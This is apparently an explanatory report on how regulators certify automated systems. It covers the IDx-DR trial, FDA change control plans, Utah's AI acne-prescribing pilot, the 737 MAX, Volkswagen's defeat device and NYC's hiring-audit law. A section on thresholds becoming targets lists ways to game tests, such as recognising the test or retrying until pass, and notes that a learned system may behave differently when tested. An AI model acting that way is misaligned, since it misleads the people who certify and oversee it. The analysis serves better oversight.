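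UN members are trying to reduce these differences. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a workshop, running until November 2028, where authorities can compare how they apply the rules. They are also discussing shared safety indicators, including measures that give a warning before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested some of these measures on American driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on following distance rated a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 83% for time to collision. Both measures could help authorities compare fleets, although following distance is little use for judging how a shuttle drives near pedestrians.

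Consumer Reports suggests a simpler improvement: reporting the distance driven along with the crashes. Six crashes in a million kilometres is ten times the rate of six in ten million. Consumer Reports also suggests that manufacturers state whether the vehicle was outside its operational design domain, whether a relevant system had failed and whether a remote operator was involved. An authority could then compare the declared domain with what happened on the road.

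Individual countries can add their own numbers. China published a mandatory standard for automated driving in July 2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. China's representative had earlier told the UN working party that the national rules would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. Such additions make approvals within a country easier to compare, but bring back some of the national differences the UN rules were meant to remove.

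Authorities could avoid much of this by standardising the numbers inside the safety case. They could fix one reference driver for common situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a car cutting in, and require every manufacturer to report its results against it, separately for day, night and rain. A manufacturer could still argue that a different driver model suits its vehicle better, but would have to report results against both. Authorities could keep the formula for vehicles that cut in as a minimum for every car, since any authority can check it on a track. Manufacturers would still have to argue that their vehicles are safe in situations the standard numbers don't cover, such as at the tram line and the school gate.

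## Medical AI: thresholds and changes fixed in advance

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The new UN rules for automated driving leave most numbers to each manufacturer's safety case, but the FDA based its decision partly on a trial with numerical goals, which the company had discussed with the agency beforehand and which anyone can compare with the published results.

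### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The developers locked the software before the trial, so they could not adjust it in response to the results. Ordinary clinic staff with four hours of training photographed each patient's eyes and ran the system. Certified photographers separately took wider, stereoscopic images and a scan of the retina's layers, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images to provide the reference standard.

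The trial had one goal for sensitivity (also called recall), the share of patients with more-than-mild retinopathy whom the system detects, and another for specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system correctly clears.

| | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval | Raw count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 173 of 198 |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 556 of 621 |

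The results differ slightly from the raw counts because they come from a statistical model. For specificity, the model also corrects for the recruitment of extra patients likely to have the disease.

The whole interval for specificity lies above its goal, but the interval for sensitivity starts more than three points below its goal. The best estimate of sensitivity was above 85%, but the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true figure is at least 85%. To show that, the system would have had to find about 179 of the 198 patients. The trial still had some power to reject a poor system, since one with a true sensitivity of 80% would have had only about a 3% chance of reaching 85% with this many patients.

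The trial also had to show statistically that sensitivity was above a lower limit. Forty patients had no complete reference grading, and if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a confidence interval starting at 76.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues state that even this would have been good enough to rule out inferiority, so the limit was at most 76.7%. A certifier who reads "85%" in such a trial should ask whether only the estimate has to reach 85% or the data have to show statistically that the true value does.

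Whether 85% is high enough depends on the alternative. In earlier studies using the same grading scale, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. The system flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose retinopathy threatened their sight, so the cases it missed were mostly less serious.

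### What the trial left untested

Another 33 patients got no diagnosis because the system classified their photographs as too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. If those 10 count as missed, the system detected 173 of 208 cases, or 83%, which is below the goal. Leaving them out is defensible because a clinic that gets no result can send the patient to a specialist, but the sensitivity figure then applies only to patients with usable photographs. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the system's results with an ophthalmologist's examination, and both sensitivity and specificity fell when the researchers counted patients with no photograph or an unreadable one.

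These patients were not a random sample. Among the 73 whose results the researchers could not analyse, whatever the reason, 48% had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the others. Black participants made up 47% of this group and 28% of the others. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but the gap between those two shares, taken alone, is larger than chance would readily explain.

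The trial also showed no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but it was too small to settle the question for every group. Only 12 of the participants analysed were Asian, and at the trial's average disease rate, about three of them would have had the disease.

Measured sensitivity also depends on who takes the pictures and who grades them. An almost identical version of the system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set, ten points higher than in the clinics. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of such systems, cites a Dutch study in which sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard, so the same system could pass an 85% goal under one standard and fail it under another.

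The researchers did not design the trial to test for other eye diseases. The system did not flag 6 patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. A patient with a negative result might wrongly conclude that their eyes are healthy and skip a full examination.

The trial also did not measure whether screening prevents vision loss. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* reports that most studies of AI eye screening measure diagnostic accuracy rather than patient outcomes. Because the developers had locked the software, the trial's results apply only to that version.

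### How a change control plan works

Manufacturers of medical devices normally need new permission from the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets them get that permission in advance. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance covers all three main routes to the American market, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

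A plan has three parts, which *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, lists as a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. For an eye-screening system, the process might run as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model on photographs from two more types of camera.
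2. It writes a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update. The protocol includes acceptance criteria, the results that a new version has to achieve before release.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change. Training on new cameras might, for example, make the model worse with the old ones, so the protocol should include a test on both.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
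5. When the manufacturer later retrains the model, it follows the protocol. If the new version meets every criterion, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. A change outside the plan may still need one.

The AI Act has a similar exemption for changes determined in advance, but for most high-risk uses the provider assesses its own plan. Under the American procedure, the regulator sees the acceptance criteria before anyone trains the new model.

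The developers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, have updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same statistical goals for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers had to keep each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also had to show that the new version was "non-inferior" to the previous one in each subgroup, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin.

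### A retrained model that passes overall

Suppose the plan for an eye-screening system requires a sensitivity of at least 85% overall, and allows a loss of at most 5 percentage points in any subgroup. The manufacturer runs the approved version and a retrained one on the same 1,000 patients with the disease. The figures are illustrative:

| Patients | Number | Found by approved version | Found by retrained version |
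|---|---|---|---|
| Without cataracts | 800 | 704 (88%) | 744 (93%) |
| With cataracts | 200 | 168 (84%) | 150 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 872 (87.2%) | 894 (89.4%) |

The retrained version is better overall and well above 85%. But its sensitivity for patients with cataracts has dropped by 9 points, so the manufacturer is not allowed to release it. If the plan had set only an overall criterion, the update would have gone to every clinic.

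The blocked update would have found 40 more patients in one group and 18 fewer in the other. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that the net gain of 22 patients justifies releasing it. The subgroup criterion is based on a different judgement, that people with cataracts should not lose protection they already have so that others can gain. The manufacturer and the FDA have to make that judgement when they agree on the plan, before either knows which group will lose.

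The manufacturer might also be able to avoid the choice by keeping the approved version for patients with cataracts and using the new one for everyone else. It could do so without a new application only if the plan included that option.

A small test would probably miss the problem. In the IDx-DR trial, about 10% of the analysed patients had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade. If these patients had retinopathy at the average rate, about 20 of them had it. Among those 20, the approved version in the example would find about 17 cases and the retrained version about 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The plan should therefore fix the minimum number of patients in each subgroup as well as the margin.

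The number of patients needed can be large. Suppose both versions perform equally well for patients with cataracts but disagree about 1 patient in 10. With 200 such patients, the manufacturer would have only about a 60% chance of showing, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the new version is within the 5-point margin. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 310 patients.

Small losses can also add up over repeated updates. If each version only has to be within 5 points of the one before, four updates could reduce the sensitivity for patients with cataracts from 84% to 64% without breaking the rule. The overall goal would not necessarily prevent this, because cataract patients are a minority. A plan should therefore compare every new version with the version the FDA originally approved, or set a fixed minimum for each subgroup.

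### How many plans exist, and what outsiders can see

Plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (17%) had a plan. More than half of those 28 were in radiology.

The same study suggests that outsiders would struggle to check for problems like the one with cataracts. Only 73 of the 168 public summaries reported patients' sex, and only 26 reported their race or ethnicity. A hospital reading these summaries often cannot tell whether the original test included enough patients like its own, let alone whether a later update made the device worse for them. Manufacturers could solve this by publishing the acceptance criteria and the results for each subgroup.

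A change control plan also covers only changes the manufacturer makes. If a clinic replaces its cameras, the sensitivity of even a locked model may fall. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, separate FDA draft guidance from 2025 discusses monitoring plans to detect such drift after a device goes on sale.

### Does fixing changes in advance block improvement?

Developers of other software may release new versions every week. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao calls a document-based certification process that takes years untenable for models that change weekly or daily. Delay can also harm patients. Suppose 10,000 people with retinopathy use the screening system each year, and an update would detect the disease in 22 more of every 1,000. If approval took six months longer than necessary, 110 people would be left undiagnosed.

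Supporters of change control plans answer this objection by arguing that fixing the changes in advance makes frequent updates possible. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* contrasts these plans with traditional approval, which assumes that a device stays the same throughout its life. The surgeons also warn in their white paper that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients.

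The reply is convincing for routine retraining but less so for improvements nobody foresaw. A manufacturer that planned to add cameras might discover a much better way to detect swelling of the retina, and that change would probably need a new application. The manufacturer could have written a broader plan, but the FDA would have known less about what it was approving. A new application is reasonable here, because the original evidence may no longer apply.

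Zhao proposes to speed up the process with an automatic gate. Each test result becomes a machine-readable record with a metric, a value, the test conditions and a hash that ties it to one exact model. Software then compares the records with a written policy and blocks any release that breaks it. In the example above, the gate would stop the retrained model within seconds if someone had written a rule for patients with cataracts, and would otherwise release it.

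Each update needs fresh test cases, which could mean finding another 310 people with both cataracts and retinopathy, and experts to grade their images. Collecting this evidence may take months, even if automation speeds up retraining and paperwork. Regulators could maintain large test sets that manufacturers never see, so that they could test an update independently within days.

### Medicine factories: no answer below a set confidence

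In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, which would add stricter rules for AI in the manufacture of medicines to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. The comment period ended that October, and the final wording could differ. The draft concerns critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, such as a camera system that inspects vials of an injectable drug.

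The draft requires a model in a critical use to be static, meaning it does not keep learning while it works, and deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI, including large language models, from critical uses. In less critical work, a qualified person has to take responsibility for the output. Manufacturers could still improve a model by retraining it and testing it again as a controlled change.

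An expert in the manufacturing process has to define the acceptance criteria, and the manufacturer has to document and approve them before testing. The criteria may differ between subgroups, for example between clear and coloured glass. They must be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. If human inspectors find 94% of defective vials, the model has to find at least 94%. The manufacturer therefore has to measure its inspectors' performance first, which gives an auditor a definite baseline.

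The draft also calls for a confidence threshold where applicable. When the model's confidence is very low, the manufacturer should consider having it report "undecided" instead of making a prediction. Suppose a system inspects 100,000 vials, 200 of them defective, and wrongly passes 10. With a threshold, it might leave 3,000 vials undecided, including 7 of those 10. If human inspectors then catch all 7, only 3 defective vials reach patients. The model's confidence on those 3 was above the threshold, so catching them this way would require a higher one.

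A manufacturer could raise the threshold until people inspected nearly every vial, and the model would then make almost no mistakes on the few it still judged. The declared error rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the share of undecided cases, just as IDx-DR's sensitivity is meaningful only alongside the number of unreadable photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues did report how often the photographs were readable, as an "imageability" rate of 96.1%.

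### Utah: loosening supervision in stages

Utah is changing how closely doctors supervise an AI system rather than changing the system. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI issues first-time acne prescriptions to adults without a visit to a doctor. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages, based on the company's announcement:

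| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

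To move to the next stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The company published these acceptance thresholds before the results came in.

Results from 100 to 500 cases are fairly weak evidence. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 500 patients, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests could add a good deal of evidence if outsiders could examine them.

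Agreement is also a crude measure because it counts a preference for a slightly different cream the same as an objection to a dangerous prescription. Physicians may also be inclined to accept the AI's proposal if they see it first. A stricter safeguard is that non-topical medications go to the company's clinicians. Ordinary software can enforce this rule as an invariant, and an auditor can check it against a list of drugs.

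The announced targets determine when supervision may loosen, but ABC News reports no error rate at which it would tighten again. A serious adverse event in stage 2 would block the move to stage 3, but stage 3 is the last stage, so an event there would have no further move to block. The detailed safety protocol attached to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) may contain a rule for restoring closer supervision. If it does not, adding one would require the company's consent, because every party has to sign an amendment to the protocol.

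Such a rule would be easy to write. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month in stage 3, so physicians review 100, and the pilot returns to stage 2 if they disagree with 10 or more. If the true disagreement rate stayed at 5%, the rule would cause a false alarm about once in three years. If the rate rose to 10%, the rule would have a 55% chance of triggering in the first month and a 91% chance within three. The rule would be much less useful for detecting rare dangers. If 1 prescription in 1,000 were seriously wrong, a month's sample would have only about a 10% chance of including one, so the state would have to rely on reports of side effects.

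The state receives monthly reports with the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of AI Policy also expects quarterly public reports for its pilots in general, disclosing the current phase and the dates of moves between phases. Adding the number of disagreements to those reports would let outsiders check whether each move was justified.

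The agreement lasts 12 months and is not an endorsement by the state. The company may not use its terms of service to exclude liability for physical or medical harm from the AI's outputs. Patients can therefore still seek compensation for a bad prescription, though only after it has injured them.

A rule for tightening supervision will matter more as the programme grows. Utah waived its own requirements for an earlier pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026). The state has now approved three new health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The wrong acne cream usually does little harm, but the same staged approach would be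 much riskier for drugs with serious side effects.

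## What regulators and certifiers must be able to do

Utah can tighten its supervision of an AI prescriber only if officials hear about the system's errors, understand them and have the power to act. The questions that EASA suggested to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 also cover what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence the authorities themselves need, what they can review directly, and what may need independent assessment.

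EASA also suggests some first steps. An authority could form a group of specialists in safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. It could also find out where companies and its own staff already use AI, and hold informal technical talks with applicants early enough to avoid late surprises.

The list doesn't ask whether the authority is independent of the applicant or when it would suspend an approval. With those two added, an authority needs six capacities. For the emergency brake, they would mean:

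| Capacity | What the authority needs |
|---|---|
| Technical staff | Engineers who can judge whether 46,000 test encounters resemble real traffic |
| Access | Test reports, approval records and software settings on request, including ones the carmaker would rather not show |
| Independent testing | Money and facilities to buy cars anonymously and test them |
| Independence | Reviewers whose pay and careers do not depend on the carmaker's approval |
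| Incident data | Crashes, near misses and distance driven for the whole fleet |
| Power to suspend | Legal authority to stop sales or withdraw a software version, and a rule for when to use it |

### How the 737 MAX outgrew its safety assessment

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose further up when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. The flight-control function MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then decided in March 2016 to extend it to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* reports that the stabilizer's movement per activation rose from roughly 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees.

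After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from ten aviation authorities and NASA. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents, including the preliminary safety assessment, to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. Boeing's description of MCAS was also scattered across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737.

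Boeing did reconsider the hazard. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by America's National Transportation Safety Board, pilots tried the revised function in a motion simulator. Afterwards, Boeing still classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the class that normally allows about one failure in 100,000 flight hours.

But the simulator tests reproduced only the movement of the stabilizer, not the faulty sensor reading that could cause it. The test pilots felt the control column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the column, along with alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to find the cause among all these signals.

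Boeing's analysis assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would have moved about 1.1 degrees by then, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the 4-second figure. The 3-second reaction time goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. The FAA intended such figures for test pilots who know which failure is coming. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

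The 2.5-degree limit also applied to each activation, not to the total. If the pilots used their trim switches and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS acted again five seconds later. A crew that reversed only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time would be 4 degrees out of trim after four activations. On the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018, the stabilizer moved nose-down automatically more than 20 times in the last six minutes. All 189 people on board died, and 157 more died on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March.

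A better declared limit would have been the invariant that MCAS never moves the stabilizer further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. The panel thought that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a separate analysis, and that this analysis would have revealed the danger.

Boeing's analysis also contained doubtful arithmetic. For an MCAS failure classed as "hazardous", the limit was 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would still meet the limit. The panel considered this a non-standard use of the 1 in 1,000 figure, which was meant for choosing which flight tests to run. An authority needs staff who will ask where such a factor comes from.

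Boeing's main mistake was misjudging how severe the failure would be, and counting failures in service would not necessarily have exposed it. In a fleet that had flown 500,000 hours, a limit of one unwanted activation per 100,000 hours would allow about five, so two would look like a good record even if both were fatal. The authority therefore also has to check the assumptions behind each hazard's classification.

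### What delegated certification did to oversight

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve some of the evidence on its behalf, as most aviation authorities do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected to how little the FAA knew about what it had delegated, not to the delegation itself.

The FAA initially let Boeing accept about 40% of the certification plans for the 737 MAX, and more as the project went on. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too. Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. If each of the 1,500 finished one document a month, every FAA engineer would have to read about three each working day.

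The FAA also received information late and in summary form. Boeing submitted its hazard assessment too late for the agency to influence the design, and kept important assumptions in internal documents. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft flight crew manual, so the FAA board that judged training needs did not fully know what the function did. Access to documents therefore helps little unless the authority gets them while the design can still change, with the whole function described in one place.

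The panel also found signs of "undue pressure" on Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Under Boeing's procedures, they were supposed to try to settle questions internally before going to the agency. If they did speak to an FAA engineer, they had to give Boeing's certification organisation a summary of the conversation. A reviewer in that position may hesitate to report a problem that would delay the aircraft.

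The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2021), which audits the FAA, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA agreed with all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two remain open, including one to update the rule for changes to existing aircraft.

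The 737 MAX descended from an aircraft certified in 1967, and that rule required reassessment only of the parts that a change affected. The panel found that this worked for separate changes but not for their combined effects. An AI certifier who compares each retrained model only with the previous version could also miss the combined effects of successive changes.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, went further and blamed "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it regulated. The report is partisan, but its main factual criticism, insufficient oversight, agrees with the findings of the panel and the inspector general.

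Authorities also need to protect their own tests from the applicant's influence. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the agency was deciding whether the corrected aircraft could return to service. The earlier assumption about reaction times had proved wrong, so the FAA especially needed to measure them without Boeing's help.

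### Volkswagen's engines and the published test

Unlike MCAS, diesel emissions in the United States were subject to a clear limit that anyone with the right instrument could check. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's engineers could not design a diesel engine that met the limit on nitrogen oxides and would also attract enough buyers. They instead wrote the test-detecting software mentioned earlier, which recognised the standard driving cycles that regulators publish. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

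Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States, for model years 2009 to 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *Volkswagen, Defeat Devices, and the Clean Air Act* cites reports of 11 million vehicles worldwide. The company later made the detection more precise by having the software check the steering wheel angle. It added this check to existing cars through an update that it told regulators dealt with durability and emissions problems. A certifier who reads only the provider's description of an update could accept a change that does the opposite of what the description says.

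The discovery came from outside the certification process, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation. West Virginia University researchers measured emissions on the road and published their results in March 2014. California and federal regulators then asked Volkswagen for an explanation and tested the cars themselves, while Volkswagen employees gave them false technical reasons. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* dates the agency's formal notice to September 2015, 18 months after the study. A week later, the agency announced that it would add screening for such software to its compliance checks. A settlement also required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with portable equipment like that used in the study.

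A learned system might behave differently in tests even if nobody programmed it to. If most test images show the same dummy on the same track, a pedestrian detector can learn features of that scene that do not occur on the road. The certifier would see the same pattern as with Volkswagen, a good result in the test and a worse one outside it, even without any deliberate deception.

### New York's hiring law: a metric with no pass mark

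New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor to examine the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify the candidates.

The main metric is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.3 complies if the employer publishes the figure.

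Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The work took six researchers hundreds of hours because they knew of no public register and employers posted audits in different parts of their websites. Some employers and auditors erased the record of an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address. The team found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of the 500 largest American companies had published one, although an industry survey found that more than 98% of those companies use software to handle applications.

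The low number doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law. Employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether it covers them, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. An employer can decide that the law doesn't cover it because its recruiters make the final choice, and publish nothing. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which Gerchick and colleagues summarise, called this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

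Wright and colleagues found 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. These reports cover only employers that chose to publish, and Gerchick and colleagues show that many tools could fall below the threshold once missing data are considered. For example, suppose an employer knows the sex of 800 applicants, and the tool advanced 200 of 400 men and 172 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.86. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If half of them are women, and the tool advanced 55 of the men and 25 of the women, the ratio for all 1,000 applicants is 0.77.

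The metric can also fail to reflect how an employer uses the tool. For tools that score candidates, the metric under the law is based on the share of each group above the median score. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 candidates, and 80 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore examine the same tool and publish different ratios.

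Enforcement was also weak. In an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the state comptroller called the city agency's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

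DLA Piper, a law firm, advises employers on compliance, so it has some reason to emphasise the risk of enforcement. The comparison is still informative because both sides read the same documents. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but this deters little if its reviewers miss most violations. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

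### When a threshold becomes a target

Fixing a number in advance has a drawback: it tells the provider what to aim for. Economists know the problem as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to push it in one direction. Providers can do this in several ways, some of them without any intention to deceive:

| How a provider can meet the number | Example | What would expose it |
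|---|---|---|
| Recognise the test | Volkswagen's software | Tests the product cannot distinguish from normal use |
| Tune the system to familiar cases | A brake that works best for one type of dummy | New cases chosen after the provider has locked the software |
| Repeat the test until it passes | Twenty private attempts, with only the best one submitted | A record of every attempt, or a final test run by the authority |
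| Report a convenient metric | Ratios at the median, when the employer interviews only the top candidates | A metric that matches the actual decision |
| Claim that the rule does not apply | An employer that says its recruiters decide | Power to inspect companies that have filed nothing |

Repeating a test can greatly increase a provider's chance of passing it. A tunnel system that misses 1 person in 200 has about a 3% chance of passing the test of 1,400 staged crossings described earlier. If the provider could repeat the test 20 times with new crossings, it would have about a 45% chance of passing at least once.

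Regulators can solve most of these problems by publishing the limit and keeping the test cases secret, just as drivers know the speed limit but not where the police will measure their speed. In Volkswagen's case, regulators had published both the limit and the test cases. An authority can state the ranges from which it will draw speeds, light levels and types of pedestrian, then choose the cases at random after the provider has submitted the software. If manufacturers worry that the authority will make the test harder for a company it dislikes, the authority can publish a hash of the test set beforehand and reveal the cases later.

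Unannounced tests can be much smaller than approval tests if the aim is to detect large discrepancies. Suppose the brake misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in approval tests but 1 in 250 on the road, a 40-fold difference like Volkswagen's. In 750 surprise encounters, the authority would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. If the brake performed as declared, that chance would be only 7%, so a single miss would justify a closer look. The same test would be nearly useless for detecting a brake that was only twice as bad as declared, which would have a 14% chance of producing a miss.

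Varied test data help prevent tuning to the test, but only for the variations the authority has thought of. Field monitoring can reveal failures outside them. It worked well for diesel engines because a portable instrument measures the exhaust independently of the car's software. Missed pedestrians are harder to count without a second sensor or a review of the video. For a hiring tool, the authority could compare the people the employer interviewed with everyone who applied.

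Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own metrics instead of only checking the company's, and that they protect the criteria against gaming. These recommendations partly conflict with fixing everything in advance. A reasonable compromise is for the authority to fix the acceptance threshold publicly and leave auditors free to investigate anything else. What they find could start a review without changing the threshold after the fact.

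### Certifiers: numbers, skills and payment

Davis and colleagues identify three conditions for audits in aerospace: independent external auditors, a traceable process based on a standard, and tests at the same level as the possible fault, so a possible fault in a whole system requires a test of the whole system. They note that work described as an AI audit often does not meet such conditions.

The delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties is one sign that few assessors are ready. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that most outside assessments of the most advanced general-purpose models relied on public information and products. Developers who gave outsiders more access usually did so under individual contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments.

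The competence of reviewers and auditors is as much of a problem as their number. New York's agency had staff to review bias audits, but they missed most of the problems that the comptroller's staff found. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different levels and specialities, so that a firm qualified to test cybersecurity would not automatically be qualified to assess a company's safety management. They also want a non-profit body, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies, to supervise AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones.

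The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that fails too many clients may lose business to a more lenient one, even if no client asks for a favour. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. One option is for the authority to collect a fee from every provider and assign the auditors, so that a company could not reward a lenient auditor with more work.

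Estimates of assessment costs are rough. The figures from Brundage and colleagues for their four assurance levels apply to the leading AI developers and may not hold for a brake or a camera system. The cost per product also depends on how many units share it. A $500,000 assessment adds $5 to the price of each of 100,000 cars, but $50,000 to each of ten tunnel systems. Authorities could reduce the cost to small providers by maintaining shared test facilities, although each provider would still have to pay for examining its own design.

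### Self-assessment or an outside examiner?

Self-assessment has advantages, despite the scandals. A provider's engineers know the system best, can start at once, and can repeat an assessment after every update. Outside experts are scarce, so sending every product to them would cause long queues and hurried reviews. Even after two crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review described delegation as giving authorities access to a pool of expertise.

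The MCAS case weakens the argument from expertise. Boeing had far more engineers than the FAA and still did not test how pilots would respond to the faulty sensor reading and all the alarms it triggered. Designers under schedule pressure have reasons not to ask what happens if the pilot takes ten seconds to respond. An outside reviewer doesn't need to know the aircraft better than its designers. It may be enough to ask that question and have the authority to insist on an answer.

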